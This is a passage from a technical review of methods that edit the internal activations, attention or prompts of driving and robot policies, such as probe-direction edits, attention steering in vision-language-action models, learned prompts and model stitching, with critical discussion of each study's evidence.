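Averaging the directions can also make a prediction worse, because a moving car occupies different cells at different times and the directions for those cells may conflict. If the two-second direction were $(0.6, -1.2)$, the same procedure would lower the one-second score for the correct cell from −0.4 to −0.8.

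Even a large change in these scores reveals little about the policy, because the edit is built from the probe's own weights. Changes in the ego plan are more informative, because the plan can change only if later layers use the edited vector.

### Adaptiveness and recovery

Jeon and colleagues ran two tests. The adaptiveness test changes a prediction, correct or not, so that the ego plan should change too. In most cases, they placed another vehicle on the ego vehicle's predicted path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they changed the predicted traffic so that the ego vehicle should speed up, for example by moving the vehicle in front farther ahead. The recovery test replaces a wrong prediction with the correct one and checks whether the ego plan becomes safer or closer to the recorded path.

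The researchers labelled 100 scenes for each model and removed unsuitable ones, such as those with short paths or no other traffic. The table shows how often the decoded ego plan changed as intended.

| | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART (imitation learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Adaptiveness | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
| Adaptiveness: change route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
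| Adaptiveness: speed up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Adaptiveness: slow down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

The published figures for SMART are slightly inconsistent, as the three types of adaptiveness case add up to 34 of 50.

The recovery samples are too small to compare the models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 48% to 100% for 5 successes out of 5, and 25% to 75% for 8 out of 16. Pooling the three models gives 20 successes out of 34, or 59%.

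The researchers also selected the cases. The behaviour-cloning policy's probe had an F1 score below 10% for surrounding vehicles, so it probably mispredicts some vehicle's future in almost every scene. Yet only 16 of that policy's 59 cases were recovery cases, which suggests that the researchers looked for more than a misprediction, such as an ego plan that seemed wrong. The success rate might differ for a random sample of mispredictions, or for mispredictions that lead to collisions.

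A wrong reading can also come from an error in the probe. If the policy encodes the correct future in a form that a linear probe cannot read, the edit changes a vector that was already right.

### Random labels and failed edits

The counts above would be weak evidence about prediction if any large change to a vehicle's vector disturbed the ego plan. To test for this, Jeon and colleagues compared correct labels with random ones, but they report only five examples, all chosen from successful recoveries.

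In one behaviour-cloning example, correcting the predictions for two vehicles made the ego plan slightly faster, while random labels left it unchanged. In a reinforcement-learning example, the policy had mispredicted the vehicle ahead. With the correct label, the ego plan no longer went off the road after two seconds, but with a random label it ended up in the wrong place after four. In the SMART example, a random label produced a zigzag plan. These examples suggest that the content of the edit matters, but without counts it is unclear how often a random label would also have improved the plan.

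Behaviour cloning failed in 15 adaptiveness cases, and in 11 of them the ego vehicle should have sped up. In one illustrated case, the researchers moved several vehicles, and the ego plan still stayed in the same cells. The grid may be too coarse to show part of the response. Each cell is 12.5 metres long, and accelerating by 1 metre per second squared takes the ego vehicle only 0.5 metres further after one second and 8 metres further after four. A change of route is easier to detect, because even a small sideways shift can cross the cell boundary in the middle of the ego vehicle's path. But the other two models sped up in most cases on a grid of the same size, so cell size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

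Some of the expected responses are also debatable. In two of the behaviour-cloning failures, the researchers made the vehicle behind go faster and expected the ego vehicle to speed up, but a careful driver might reasonably keep a steady speed.

The reinforcement-learning policy had more trouble changing lanes. With SMART, two corrections made the ego plan worse. When the researchers corrected another vehicle's encoded direction of travel, the ego plan turned the wrong way.

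### Edits to a planning agent

The method in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) inspired this experiment. The agent in that paper plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For each square of the board, linear probes could be used to predict whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The researchers changed the agent's plan by adding a probe direction $w_k$ to the vector $g$ for a square, giving $g' = g + w_k$.

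The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short option. At every step, the researchers added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction pointing along the long route until the agent or box had set off that way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

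With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long path in 98.8% of path levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of box levels. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, random vectors succeeded in about a third of levels of both kinds, so even a meaningless edit can often produce the desired behaviour. The success rate also varied between sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points in the path levels. Jeon and colleagues' five examples are therefore too few to establish a baseline.

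Bush and colleagues also tried to help the agent with 200 levels that it always failed unless they gave it extra time to compute before moving. Edits that indicated the right moves let it solve some of these levels without the extra time. As in Jeon and colleagues' similar recovery test, the researchers had to know the right answer. The layer also made a difference. In the second layer, edits to the agent's path worked well, but edits to the box's route did no better than random vectors. Weak and strong edits were less successful than moderate ones, and the researchers suggest that strong ones push the vectors outside their normal range.

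Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's encoding of its own plan and then observed how it played whole levels. Jeon and colleagues edited the encoding of other vehicles and used a probe to read the effect on the ego plan. Their experiment tests a link between prediction and planning that the Sokoban experiment does not, but a probe measures the outcome less directly than observing the agent's play.

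A probe's direction may not be the best one to edit. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar Sokoban agent and found that individual parts of its memory, called channels, encode planned moves. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for editing probe directions. For box movement, the success rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

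### Control vectors for traffic forecasts

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner edited models that forecast the paths of road users. They found the directions for these edits by comparing opposites rather than using a probe's weights. For speed, they subtracted the internal vectors of slow road users from those of fast ones and extracted the main direction of the differences. They refined this direction with a sparse autoencoder and added the resulting control vector, scaled by a strength $\tau$, to the vectors that encode a road user's past motion.

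In the model RedMotion, an edit with a strength of −50 reduced that road user's forecast speed by roughly 50%. The forecast speed varied almost linearly with the strength for changes of up to 50% in either direction. Taş and Wagner then tested the model on recordings altered so that road users travelled at about half their original speed. Without the edit, the best of the model's six forecasts was wrong by 3.27 metres on average. With a strength of −50, this error fell to 1.17 metres. The edit added about 1 millisecond to a computation that took 50 milliseconds.

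Taş and Wagner knew that the speeds had halved and chose the strength to match, although strengths of −30 and −70 also reduced the error. A real system would have to estimate the change itself. The study measured forecasts for other road users, so it does not show whether an ego vehicle would have driven more safely.

The control vectors are also less specific than their names suggest. Before refinement, the speed and acceleration vectors were only 11.5 degrees apart, and the vector for changing a pedestrian into a vehicle was within 11 degrees of both, so all three edits probably have similar effects. In one example, adding a strong "turn right" vector to a car that was turning left made the model forecast that the car would stand still.

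The study also suggests that weak probes lead to imprecise edits. In one model, a probe identified speed classes with 94.5% accuracy, and a straight line explained 97% of the variation in the speed edit's effect. In a model trained on a different dataset, the probe was 75.3% accurate, and a straight line explained only 28% of the variation. This compares only two models, but it is a reason to doubt the precision of directions from Jeon and colleagues' much weaker probes.

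### The case for a causal link

Despite these weaknesses, Jeon and colleagues' experiment provides evidence that probing alone cannot. In each case, the researchers changed only the vectors of selected vehicles and kept the weights and input the same. The ego plan changed as intended in 113 of 181 cases across the three models. At least in those cases, the later layers used what an early layer encoded about other vehicles.

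When the researchers placed a vehicle on the ego vehicle's path, successful plans moved away from it or slowed down. This is the opposite of what would happen if adding the direction for a cell to another vehicle's vector simply pushed the ego plan towards that cell. Such a push could occur because the ego vehicle's vector takes in information from the other vehicles' vectors through attention.

In the 20 successful recoveries, the remaining layers produced a better plan when they received a better prediction, so the policy had probably mispredicted the vehicle rather than ignored it. Training the policy to predict other vehicles more accurately might therefore also improve its plans.

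One objection is that an edit can produce the right result in a way the network never normally does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common editing methods often create internal vectors unlike those the network computes from real inputs. This is harmless if later layers are insensitive to the difference, but the unusual vectors can also activate normally inactive parts of the network. In the two-number example, the edit doubles the vector's length. If the second number never exceeds 1 for real vehicles, the later layers have never processed a value of 2.

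Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in language models. They held later neurons within the range seen in normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons working outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammar task, where the edits were optimised to change the answer without using the model's main signal for it. Jeon and colleagues did not optimise their directions to change the ego plan, which makes the problem less likely, but they did not test for it. Liu and Chen's method can also miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

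A researcher could also change another vehicle's speed or heading in the simulator, then check whether the ego plan changes in the same way as it does after an edit to that vehicle's encoding. Gagvani and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that features' responses to edited camera images agreed moderately with their effects on braking, though some features that responded to the images had no clear effect on braking.

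### From a causal test to a repair

To use this edit on the road, a system would need to know which of up to 127 vehicles the policy had mispredicted and where that vehicle would go. In the recovery test, the researchers knew both. The policy's own probe could not supply the correct path, because the edit would then only reinforce the existing prediction. A separate forecasting model might supply it, but if its forecasts were reliable, it could be simpler to check the ego plan against them directly.

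Wrong edits could also do harm. In the adaptiveness test, the ego plan responded to 93 of 147 changed predictions (63%), many of which were deliberately false. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 need correcting, and a system edits all 10 but also wrongly edits 5% of the other 990. At the measured rates, it would fix about 6 plans and needlessly change about 31. In 28 of the test's 49 speed-up cases, the ego vehicle planned to go faster after the edit, which could cause a collision if the traffic ahead had not moved out of the way.

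Other methods work without information about the future. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a second policy that adjusts the internal features of a frozen robot policy at every step. It uses only information available at run time, such as the robots' estimated state and information about their neighbours. A similar design for driving would have to learn from past mistakes when and how to edit a vehicle's vector.

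Jeon and colleagues also measured the edit's effect only on the plan decoded by the ego probe, not on driving. The probe is imperfect, and a change in the decoded plan does not guarantee that the policy would brake or steer differently. They could have recorded the policy's next action before and after the edit, or run the simulation with the edit active.

A closed-loop test would require repeating the edit at every step, ten times a second, because the two driving policies compute new vectors from each observation. The right edit could also change during the run, because a reactive vehicle may leave its recorded path if, for example, the ego vehicle brakes.

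The strength of the edit might also need to change during the run. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a strong, constant edit kept a robot moving fast but made it much worse at its task. Reducing the edit when high speed became harmful gave a better balance between speed and success.

Jeon and colleagues' edit has no results comparable to those in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), which tested a correction to a planner's output over whole drives. On 220 routes with the camera-based planner VAD, the correction reduced collisions from 117 to 97, and the collision rate from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. Route completion rose by 15.8 percentage points, so the car did not avoid collisions just by stopping early.

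Even a successful closed-loop test would not show that the edit can help with a vehicle the detector missed. In a policy that plans from a list of detected objects, a missed vehicle has no vector to edit, and adding one would require knowing where the vehicle was.

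## Steering attention and activations in vision-language driving models

A vision-language-action model is a driving policy built around a language model that accepts images. It typically writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and then plans a path. Because it usually keeps no list of vehicles that researchers could correct, they have to alter its internal vectors, attention or prompt to change how it responds to a nearby car without retraining it.

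### From camera images to a planned path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that works in four steps:

1. A vision encoder divides each camera image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of four patches into one token. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. The language model receives these tokens along with the ego vehicle's recent motion and any navigation instructions.
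3. It writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down for a pedestrian.
4. A separate decoder starts from random numbers and refines them into accelerations and curvatures, which determine 64 waypoints over the next 6.4 seconds. It uses both the text and the image tokens.

A researcher can edit an image token, which changes what the language model receives about one part of the scene, or change the attention scores, which affects how strongly that token influences later steps. A researcher can also directly edit the hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes. A prompt adds input without changing the image tokens.

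Rewriting a driving model's explanation has little effect on the path it plans. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They changed the decision in a model's own explanation, for example from passing a stopped truck on the left to passing it on the right, and had the model plan again from the same images. They then subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the explanation. The remaining change in the path was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. Adding a missed car to the explanation would therefore probably do little to correct the path.

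Text may still matter in some situations. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that generating text affected driving on only a small fraction of routes, but could greatly improve or worsen it on those. The researchers trained a small network to use a frozen model's hidden states to determine, frame by frame, whether the model should generate text. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the success rate was 76.2%, an improvement of 8.9% over the original model.

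### Directing attention to a detected vehicle

In August 2026, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, tested whether Alpamayo-R1 plans a different path when it attends more to a particular vehicle. Their method has four steps:

1. A small detector, YOLO11-nano, finds vehicles in the latest front-camera image. The researchers select the nearest one that is 5 to 40 metres ahead and no more than 4 metres to either side.
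2. They place the detector's box over the image's grid of 18 by 10 tokens and select the tokens it covers.
3. In chosen layers, they add a bias $\lambda$ of up to 4 to the attention scores of those tokens.
4. They compare the resulting path with one planned without the bias.

The model converts attention scores into weights with a softmax. If the selected tokens originally received a share $m$ of the attention, their new share is

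$$m' = \frac{m e^{\lambda}}{m e^{\lambda} + 1 - m}$$

For example, a vehicle that received 1% of the attention would receive 2.7% with a bias of 1 and about 36% with a bias of 4.

Each comparison has to use the same random numbers in the decoder. In three test scenes, changing only the random numbers moved the path by an average of 3.23 metres, about 30 times as much as the strongest bias did.

The main test applied the bias to the last 8 of the language model's 36 layers in 50 simulated lane-change scenarios. The path moved further as the bias increased, by an average of less than 1 centimetre with a bias of 0.5 and about 17 centimetres with a bias of 4. At the strongest bias, the largest sideways shift in each scenario averaged 38 centimetres, and in one case it reached about 140 centimetres.

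How far the path moved also depended on which layers were steered. In five scenarios at the strongest bias, steering the first 8 layers moved it by 2.0 cm, the last 8 by 16.7 cm, and all 36 by 67.6 cm.

The reasoning text never changed. Prasad and colleagues checked each computation and found that the bias had reached only the trajectory decoder. The software generates text through a different attention routine, which the bias could not enter, so the unchanged text does not show that the reasoning text is robust to steering. An operator therefore could not rely on the explanation to reveal that something had altered the path.

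Prasad and colleagues do not claim that the displacement is better driving. The steered paths tended to move towards the selected vehicle, which may be harmless when following a car but dangerous when that car is an obstacle. The researchers also did not try biasing the same number of tokens on an empty part of the road, so any disturbance of attention might have moved the path, not just one directed at the vehicle.

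It is also unclear whether the car would drive the altered part of the path. In one illustrated scenario, the path barely changed for the first two seconds but had shifted about 74 centimetres sideways after six. A car replans long before then, so the small early shifts could accumulate or cancel out. The study was open-loop, so it did not test which would happen. The videos also did not include the ego vehicle's past motion, so the researchers assumed a straight line at 10 metres per second.

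The method needs a detector to find the road user first, so it cannot help with a vehicle that the detector misses. The researchers excluded scenarios without a suitable detection. The method could help only when a separate detector reports a car that the driving model gives too little weight. Even then, checking the planned path directly could be simpler, as it could be with the separate forecasts that single-vehicle edits would need.

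### What small vision-language models encode

Directing more attention to a vehicle's tokens helps only if those tokens contain useful information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, March 2026) examined this in six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a car's computer. One had extra training on driving questions. The models answer questions about images but do not plan paths.

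The researchers used CARLA to create sets of images that differed in only one fact, such as whether a pedestrian was in the road. This removes the differences in context that made it hard to tell whether RiskMonitor had found a trace of an undetected object. The object was 5 to 50 metres from the camera, with 500 images for each version of the fact at each distance. The researchers trained linear probes on the models' layers and tested them in a town the probes had not seen.

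The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models at the shortest distance, which was 10 metres for the pedestrian's side of the road and 5 metres for the rest. The probes read the last layer of the language model.

| Fact | Guessing | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian is present | 50% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Whether a traffic barrel is present | 50% | 100% | 82–100% |
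| Number of pedestrians, from 0 to 4 | 20% | 82–89% | 76–87% |
| Which of a truck's indicators is on | 50% | 89–100% | 50–100% |
| Which side of the road a pedestrian is on | 50% | 98–100% | 63–100% |
| Which way a pedestrian is walking | 50% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Which way a bicycle is moving | 50% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

A probe could read some facts from the model's activations even though the model answered incorrectly. For the truck's indicators, a probe of InternVL3.5 was right 99.9% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guessing. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, where a linear probe cannot read the fact from the last layer. A better vision encoder might fix a perceptual failure, but a cognitive failure calls for training that connects the encoded fact to the answer.

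The probes decoded most facts less accurately at greater distances. In the vision encoder, they could detect an object almost perfectly up to 20 metres away, but less accurately from 30 metres. Accuracy partly recovered in the language model's layers, perhaps because these also had access to the question. Beyond about 20 metres, the probes could no longer decode which indicator was on or which way the bicycle was moving.

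The object's size in the image probably explains much of this. A pedestrian 30 metres away was 49 by 92 pixels in the original 1920-by-1080 images. At the resolution used for attention steering, the same pedestrian would be about 15 by 27 pixels, smaller than the 32-by-32-pixel area that one token covers.

None of these tests checked whether a car was present. A car is larger than a pedestrian, so its presence may be readable at greater distances. The poor results for direction of movement are more worrying, because planning depends on which way a vehicle is heading. However, each test used a single image, and a driving policy that receives several frames has more evidence of movement.

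### Changing the description of a scene

Theodoridis and colleagues next added the probes' directions to the models' hidden states and asked the models to describe the image. This often changed the targeted fact and left the rest of the description accurate. In one example, the original description mentioned a person crossing a rural road. The description after the edit still mentioned the road, the cornfields and the red barn, but not the person.

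The edit worked for the presence of a pedestrian in 94% to 100% of usable cases, depending on the model. It did not work for direction of movement, which the probes had also decoded poorly. In the model trained on driving questions, the edit changed the number of pedestrians in the description in only 3 of 38 cases, although a probe could decode the number well. That extra training may have weakened the link between the encoded number and the text, but the researchers did not search thoroughly for the best settings.

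The success rates are somewhat generous because the researchers tried five steering strengths for each image and counted a success if any of them worked. They also left out images where the original description did not mention the fact, and they report no comparison with random directions. Their published examples of changing whether an object is present remove it from the description, but repairing a missed vehicle would require adding one.

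These edits changed only text, and better text may not lead to better driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked driving models which parts of a scene affected the ego vehicle and how its path should change if the scene were different. Across models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate with the accuracy of the planned paths, so a model that starts to mention a car after an edit may still plan a path that hits it.

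### Prompts for difficult locations

*CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes a driving model's plans by adding a learned prompt while keeping the model itself frozen. The prompt is a sequence of vectors rather than words, placed between the image tokens and the instructions. CLAP trains a separate prompt for each difficult stretch of road, such as a construction zone or a complex junction.

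The method first divides recordings from each location into hard and normal frames. A language model picks out segments that require a non-trivial decision. The method keeps those where the driving model's planning error is at least half a metre above the route average and the hard frames cluster in one place.

Training then has two stages. The first trains a prompt that pushes the hidden states of hard frames away from those of normal frames, and finds the main direction that separates them. The second keeps this prompt fixed and trains another to minimise

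$$L = L_{\text{plan}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{dir}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $L_{\text{plan}}$ is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path on hard frames. $L_{\text{dir}}$ falls as the new prompt moves the hidden states of hard frames further along the hard-scene direction. $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises any movement of the hidden states of normal frames. For example, suppose the hard-scene direction is $(1, 0)$. If the prompt moves a hard frame's hidden state by $(0.3, 0.4)$, $L_{\text{dir}}$ is −0.3 for that frame. If it moves a normal frame's hidden state by $(0.1, 0)$, $L_{\text{reg}}$ is 0.01.

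Zhu and colleagues tested CLAP on 42 locations in NAVSIM. The table shows the average distance from the human path over four seconds, in metres.

| | ReCogDrive | Alpamayo-R1.5 | DriveVLA-W0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard frames, original model | 2.125 | 2.998 | 2.116 |
| Hard frames, written warning | 2.137 | 3.130 | 2.581 |
| Hard frames, ordinary learned prompt | 1.835 | 2.385 | 1.895 |
| Hard frames, CLAP | 1.426 | 2.281 | 1.804 |
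| Normal frames, original model | 1.007 | 0.970 | 1.011 |
| Normal frames, CLAP | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.989 |

On hard frames, CLAP reduced the error by 33%, 24% and 15%, an average of 24%, without increasing it on normal frames. Because the researchers chose hard frames partly by the original model's error, almost any change to the model might appear to help. But written warnings, such as one about a construction zone ahead, did not reduce the error, so how they chose the frames is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

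Most of the benefit did not depend on the hard-scene direction. Without the first stage, ReCogDrive's error still fell to 1.515 metres, achieving about 87% of the full improvement. Replacing the direction with a random one gave an error of 1.647 metres, which was worse than omitting the first stage.

These results do not measure missed vehicles, because the hard scenes include construction zones and stop signs as well as parked cars blocking the lane, and the study does not report how often the original model failed to represent a vehicle. It also does not report collisions.

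CLAP also works only at places where other cars have recorded difficult drives. It could help with a car that stays parked in an awkward spot for a week, but it has no prompt for a slow car on an ordinary road. Changes in weather or light also reduce the benefit. When the researchers altered the test images to show rain or dusk, ReCogDrive's error on hard frames rose from 1.426 to 1.877 metres. Adding similar altered images to the training data reduced it to 1.291 metres.

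Hidden features can also improve a planner's choice between paths. Gagvani and colleagues studied a planner without a language model that picks one of 50 candidate paths by estimating the error of each. They froze the planner and trained a small network to correct these estimates using the planner's sparse features. The average path error fell by 3.44%, again in an open-loop test that did not count collisions.

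### Evidence from robots

The best evidence that editing hidden states can improve a policy's actions, and not just its text or planned path, comes from robot arms. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, recorded the hidden states of frozen robot policies during about 15 attempts at each task. From these they computed a matrix $C$ that preserves directions prominent in successful attempts but not in failed ones. During new attempts, they multiplied the hidden states in one layer by

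$$M = (1 - \beta) I + \beta C$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit from 0 to 1.

COAST raised the average success rate of GR00T N1.5, a fully trained policy, from 59% to 75% on seven simulated kitchen tasks. Retraining the policy on the same small set of attempts lowered the rate to 50%. On three real-robot tasks with 15 trials each, COAST raised another policy's success rate by an average of about 40 percentage points.

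Applying COAST to driving would require recordings of failures, and the collisions would have to be simulated. Encounters with missed vehicles also vary much more than a robot's repeated attempts at the same drawer task. However, Miao and colleagues found that a matrix fitted to one task sometimes improved performance on another, especially when the two tasks had similar failures. A correction for one type of collision might therefore work for related ones, but this needs testing.

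A system also has to detect when an edit is needed. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), hidden-state steering recovered 59.3% of a navigating robot's real-world failures, but only after a human operator noticed the robot going wrong. An operator would usually be too slow to help a car about to hit another vehicle, even if they could help a robot stuck in a loop.

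### What the methods need

| Method | Needed at run time | What stays frozen | What the tests measured | Collisions measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention steering | A detector's box around the road user | The whole driving model | Change in the planned path | No |
| Steering with probe directions | The fact to change, and a direction for it | The whole vision-language model | Change in the description | No |
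| CLAP | The car's location and a stored prompt for it | The whole driving model | Distance from the human path | No |
| COAST | A matrix fitted to the task in advance | The whole robot policy | Success at robot tasks | No, not a driving test |

CLAP and COAST do not need another component to report the missed vehicle. But the stored prompt or matrix is the same whether or not a car is there, so the edit can make the model respond to the car only if the image tokens contain some information about it. Testing an edited driving model on paired CARLA scenes, with and without the other car, could show whether it brakes only when the car is there.

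## Realigning perception with a frozen policy

A driving policy can start missing nearby vehicles after engineers replace its detector or move its cameras, even if the sensors still capture every one. The policy's later layers learned to use the old features, and the same values can now represent something else. Researchers have tried to repair this mismatch by translating the new features into the old form, without changing the policy's weights.

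### Features that change their meaning

Suppose an encoder, the part of a policy that turns sensor data into features, represents the road ahead with two numbers. It outputs (1, 0) when a car blocks the lane and (0, 1) when the lane is clear, and the rest of the policy learns to brake when the first number is large. An engineer trains a replacement encoder from different random weights, and it outputs (0, 2) for a blocked lane and (1, 0) for a clear one. The new encoder distinguishes the two cases just as well, but the rest of the policy, which is frozen, now brakes when the lane is clear and keeps its speed when a car blocks it.

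Moving the cameras can have a similar effect. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested a planner that estimates the 3D position of each pixel and adds these positions to its image features. With the cameras in their original positions, its planned path was 0.49 metres from the human driver's on average, and its collision rate was 0.32%. When the researchers rendered nuScenes scenes as if the cameras sat one metre further along the car, the average distance rose to 6.61 metres and the collision rate to 5.21%, even though the planner received the cameras' new positions.

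Next, they kept the images from the moved cameras but calculated the 3D positions as if the cameras had not moved. The positions were wrong by about a metre, yet the error fell to 0.51 metres and the collision rate to 0.29%. The unfamiliar position features, rather than the new images, had therefore caused most of the failure.

However, this open-loop test is a poor measure of whether a planner misses vehicles, because a planner can evidently do well on it without detecting any. AD-MLP, the planner that receives no information about other road users, had an error of 0.29 metres and a collision rate of 0.19% on the same benchmark.

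Changing the cameras can also make the detector itself fail. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered identical CARLA scenes with 14 camera rigs, so that only the viewing geometry differed. When they changed the cameras' field of view, three of the four detectors lost nearly all their accuracy. Training one detector on six rigs helped, but on three rigs it had not seen, its accuracy was still 38% to 71% lower than when it was trained on the rig being tested. All four detectors were weak even on the rigs they were trained on, so better ones might lose less.

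A detector that collapses in this way needs its features repaired. If the encoder works but the policy uses its output incorrectly, the repair should go between the encoder and the policy.

### Stitching a new encoder to an old policy

Model stitching trains a small layer that translates one network's features into a form another network can use. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests it on RAMBLE, an end-to-end driving system from *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024). RAMBLE's encoder compresses camera images and lidar points into features. A transformer uses the features to predict how the scene will develop, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next waypoint. A decoder also turns the features into a labelled overhead map of the surroundings. This helps train the encoder, but the policy does not use the map.

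Fitting a linear stitcher requires paired observations, which are readings of the same moment from the old and new sensors. The old encoder turns its reading into a vector $z_1$, and the new encoder turns the other into $z_2$. The researchers then find the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that bring the translated vectors as close as possible to the old ones:

$$\min_{A,b} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert A z_2^{(i)} + b - z_1^{(i)} \rVert^2$$

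This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training. Li and colleagues used 2,048 pairs. In the two-number example, one solution is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0$$

which turns (0, 2) back into (1, 0) and (1, 0) back into (0, 1). The frozen policy then brakes for the car again.

Real features rarely match this neatly, and least squares gives every pair the same weight. If only a few of the 2,048 pairs show a car pulling out of a side road, a map can discard the information about that car and still have a small total error.

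The second stitcher is a 1 × 1 convolution. It works on a grid of features with 32 numbers in each cell, and multiplies every cell's numbers by the same 32 × 32 matrix. That gives it 1,024 main weights. Batch normalisation then rescales the result. Li and colleagues trained this stitcher for one pass through recorded CARLA data, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(q_1(T(p_2(o_2))),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert T(p_2(o_2)) - p_1(o_1) \rVert^2$$

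Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new encoders, $o_1$ and $o_2$ their paired observations, and $T$ is the stitcher. The old decoder $q_1$ turns the translated features into a map, which the first term compares with the true map $y$. The second term is optional and keeps the translated features close to the old ones. Only the stitcher's weights change. The first term requires labels but no pairs, and the second can be computed from unlabeled pairs.

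### Driving scores after three updates

Li and colleagues tested three updates in closed-loop CARLA simulations. In the first, they retrained the same encoder from a different random start. In the second, they replaced a rig of four wide-angle cameras with one of six mostly narrower cameras. In the third, they paired a policy trained in CARLA with an encoder trained on real nuScenes images. The table shows the driving scores. The original system scored 98.58.

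| Update | No action | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| New sensors | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Real to simulated images | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

Retraining means training everything after the encoder from scratch, and fine-tuning means continuing to train from the old weights. The first row is the clearest evidence that features can change meaning. The sensors and training data had not changed, yet the driving score fell by almost two thirds, and a linear map restored nearly all of it.

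After the sensor change, the convolutional stitcher came within about 6 points of retraining and took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18. Fine-tuning took about 19 hours and the linear stitcher took 0.02. Retraining needed 70,000 steps of simulated driving to recover 90% of the original performance, while the stitchers needed none. However, Li and colleagues did not count the recorded samples that the stitchers learned from as driving steps.

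The remaining 6 points could still matter for safety. With the convolutional stitcher, the car completed 97.11% of the route on average, so penalties lowered its score by about 5.9 points. The study does not report collisions separately. If every penalty were a 40-point deduction for hitting one vehicle on an otherwise complete route, about 15% of the routes would include a collision. The same calculation gives 6% after retraining.

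### Labels, pairs and a single scenario

All these scores come from one type of scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction without signals and merges into dense traffic. This tests whether the policy responds to other vehicles, but RAMBLE handles it unusually well. In *From Imitation to Exploration*, RAMBLE scored 96.51 in this scenario, compared with 44.52 at blocked intersections and 41.67 with a hazard at the side of the lane. Stitching may work less well where the original policy has less margin for error.

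Li and colleagues attribute the convolutional stitcher's advantage to a more expressive mapping. But a 1 × 1 convolution is also linear, and batch normalisation normally just scales and shifts each channel after training. Unlike the linear stitcher, the convolutional one learned from true maps, and probably from many more frames than the 2,048 pairs. Training a linear stitcher on the same maps and frames would show whether the labels made the difference.

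Labels probably also explain why even retraining barely helped in the last row of the table. Retraining replaced the layers after the encoder but kept the encoder itself, which had learned from real images and performed poorly on simulated ones. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between its decoded maps and the true maps, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With its own decoder, the encoder scored 0.501 on nuScenes but only 0.178 in CARLA. With the convolutional stitcher and the CARLA decoder, it scored 0.499 in CARLA. Its features therefore contained far more information about the simulated scene than its own decoder could extract.

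The retrained policy had access to the same features, but it had to learn what they meant from driving rewards, while the stitcher was trained with the correct map for every frame. A fairer comparison would also train the encoder further on those labelled CARLA frames. The direction of the shift is unusual too, since developers more often want to move a policy from simulation to real roads, where a correct map of every frame isn't automatically available.

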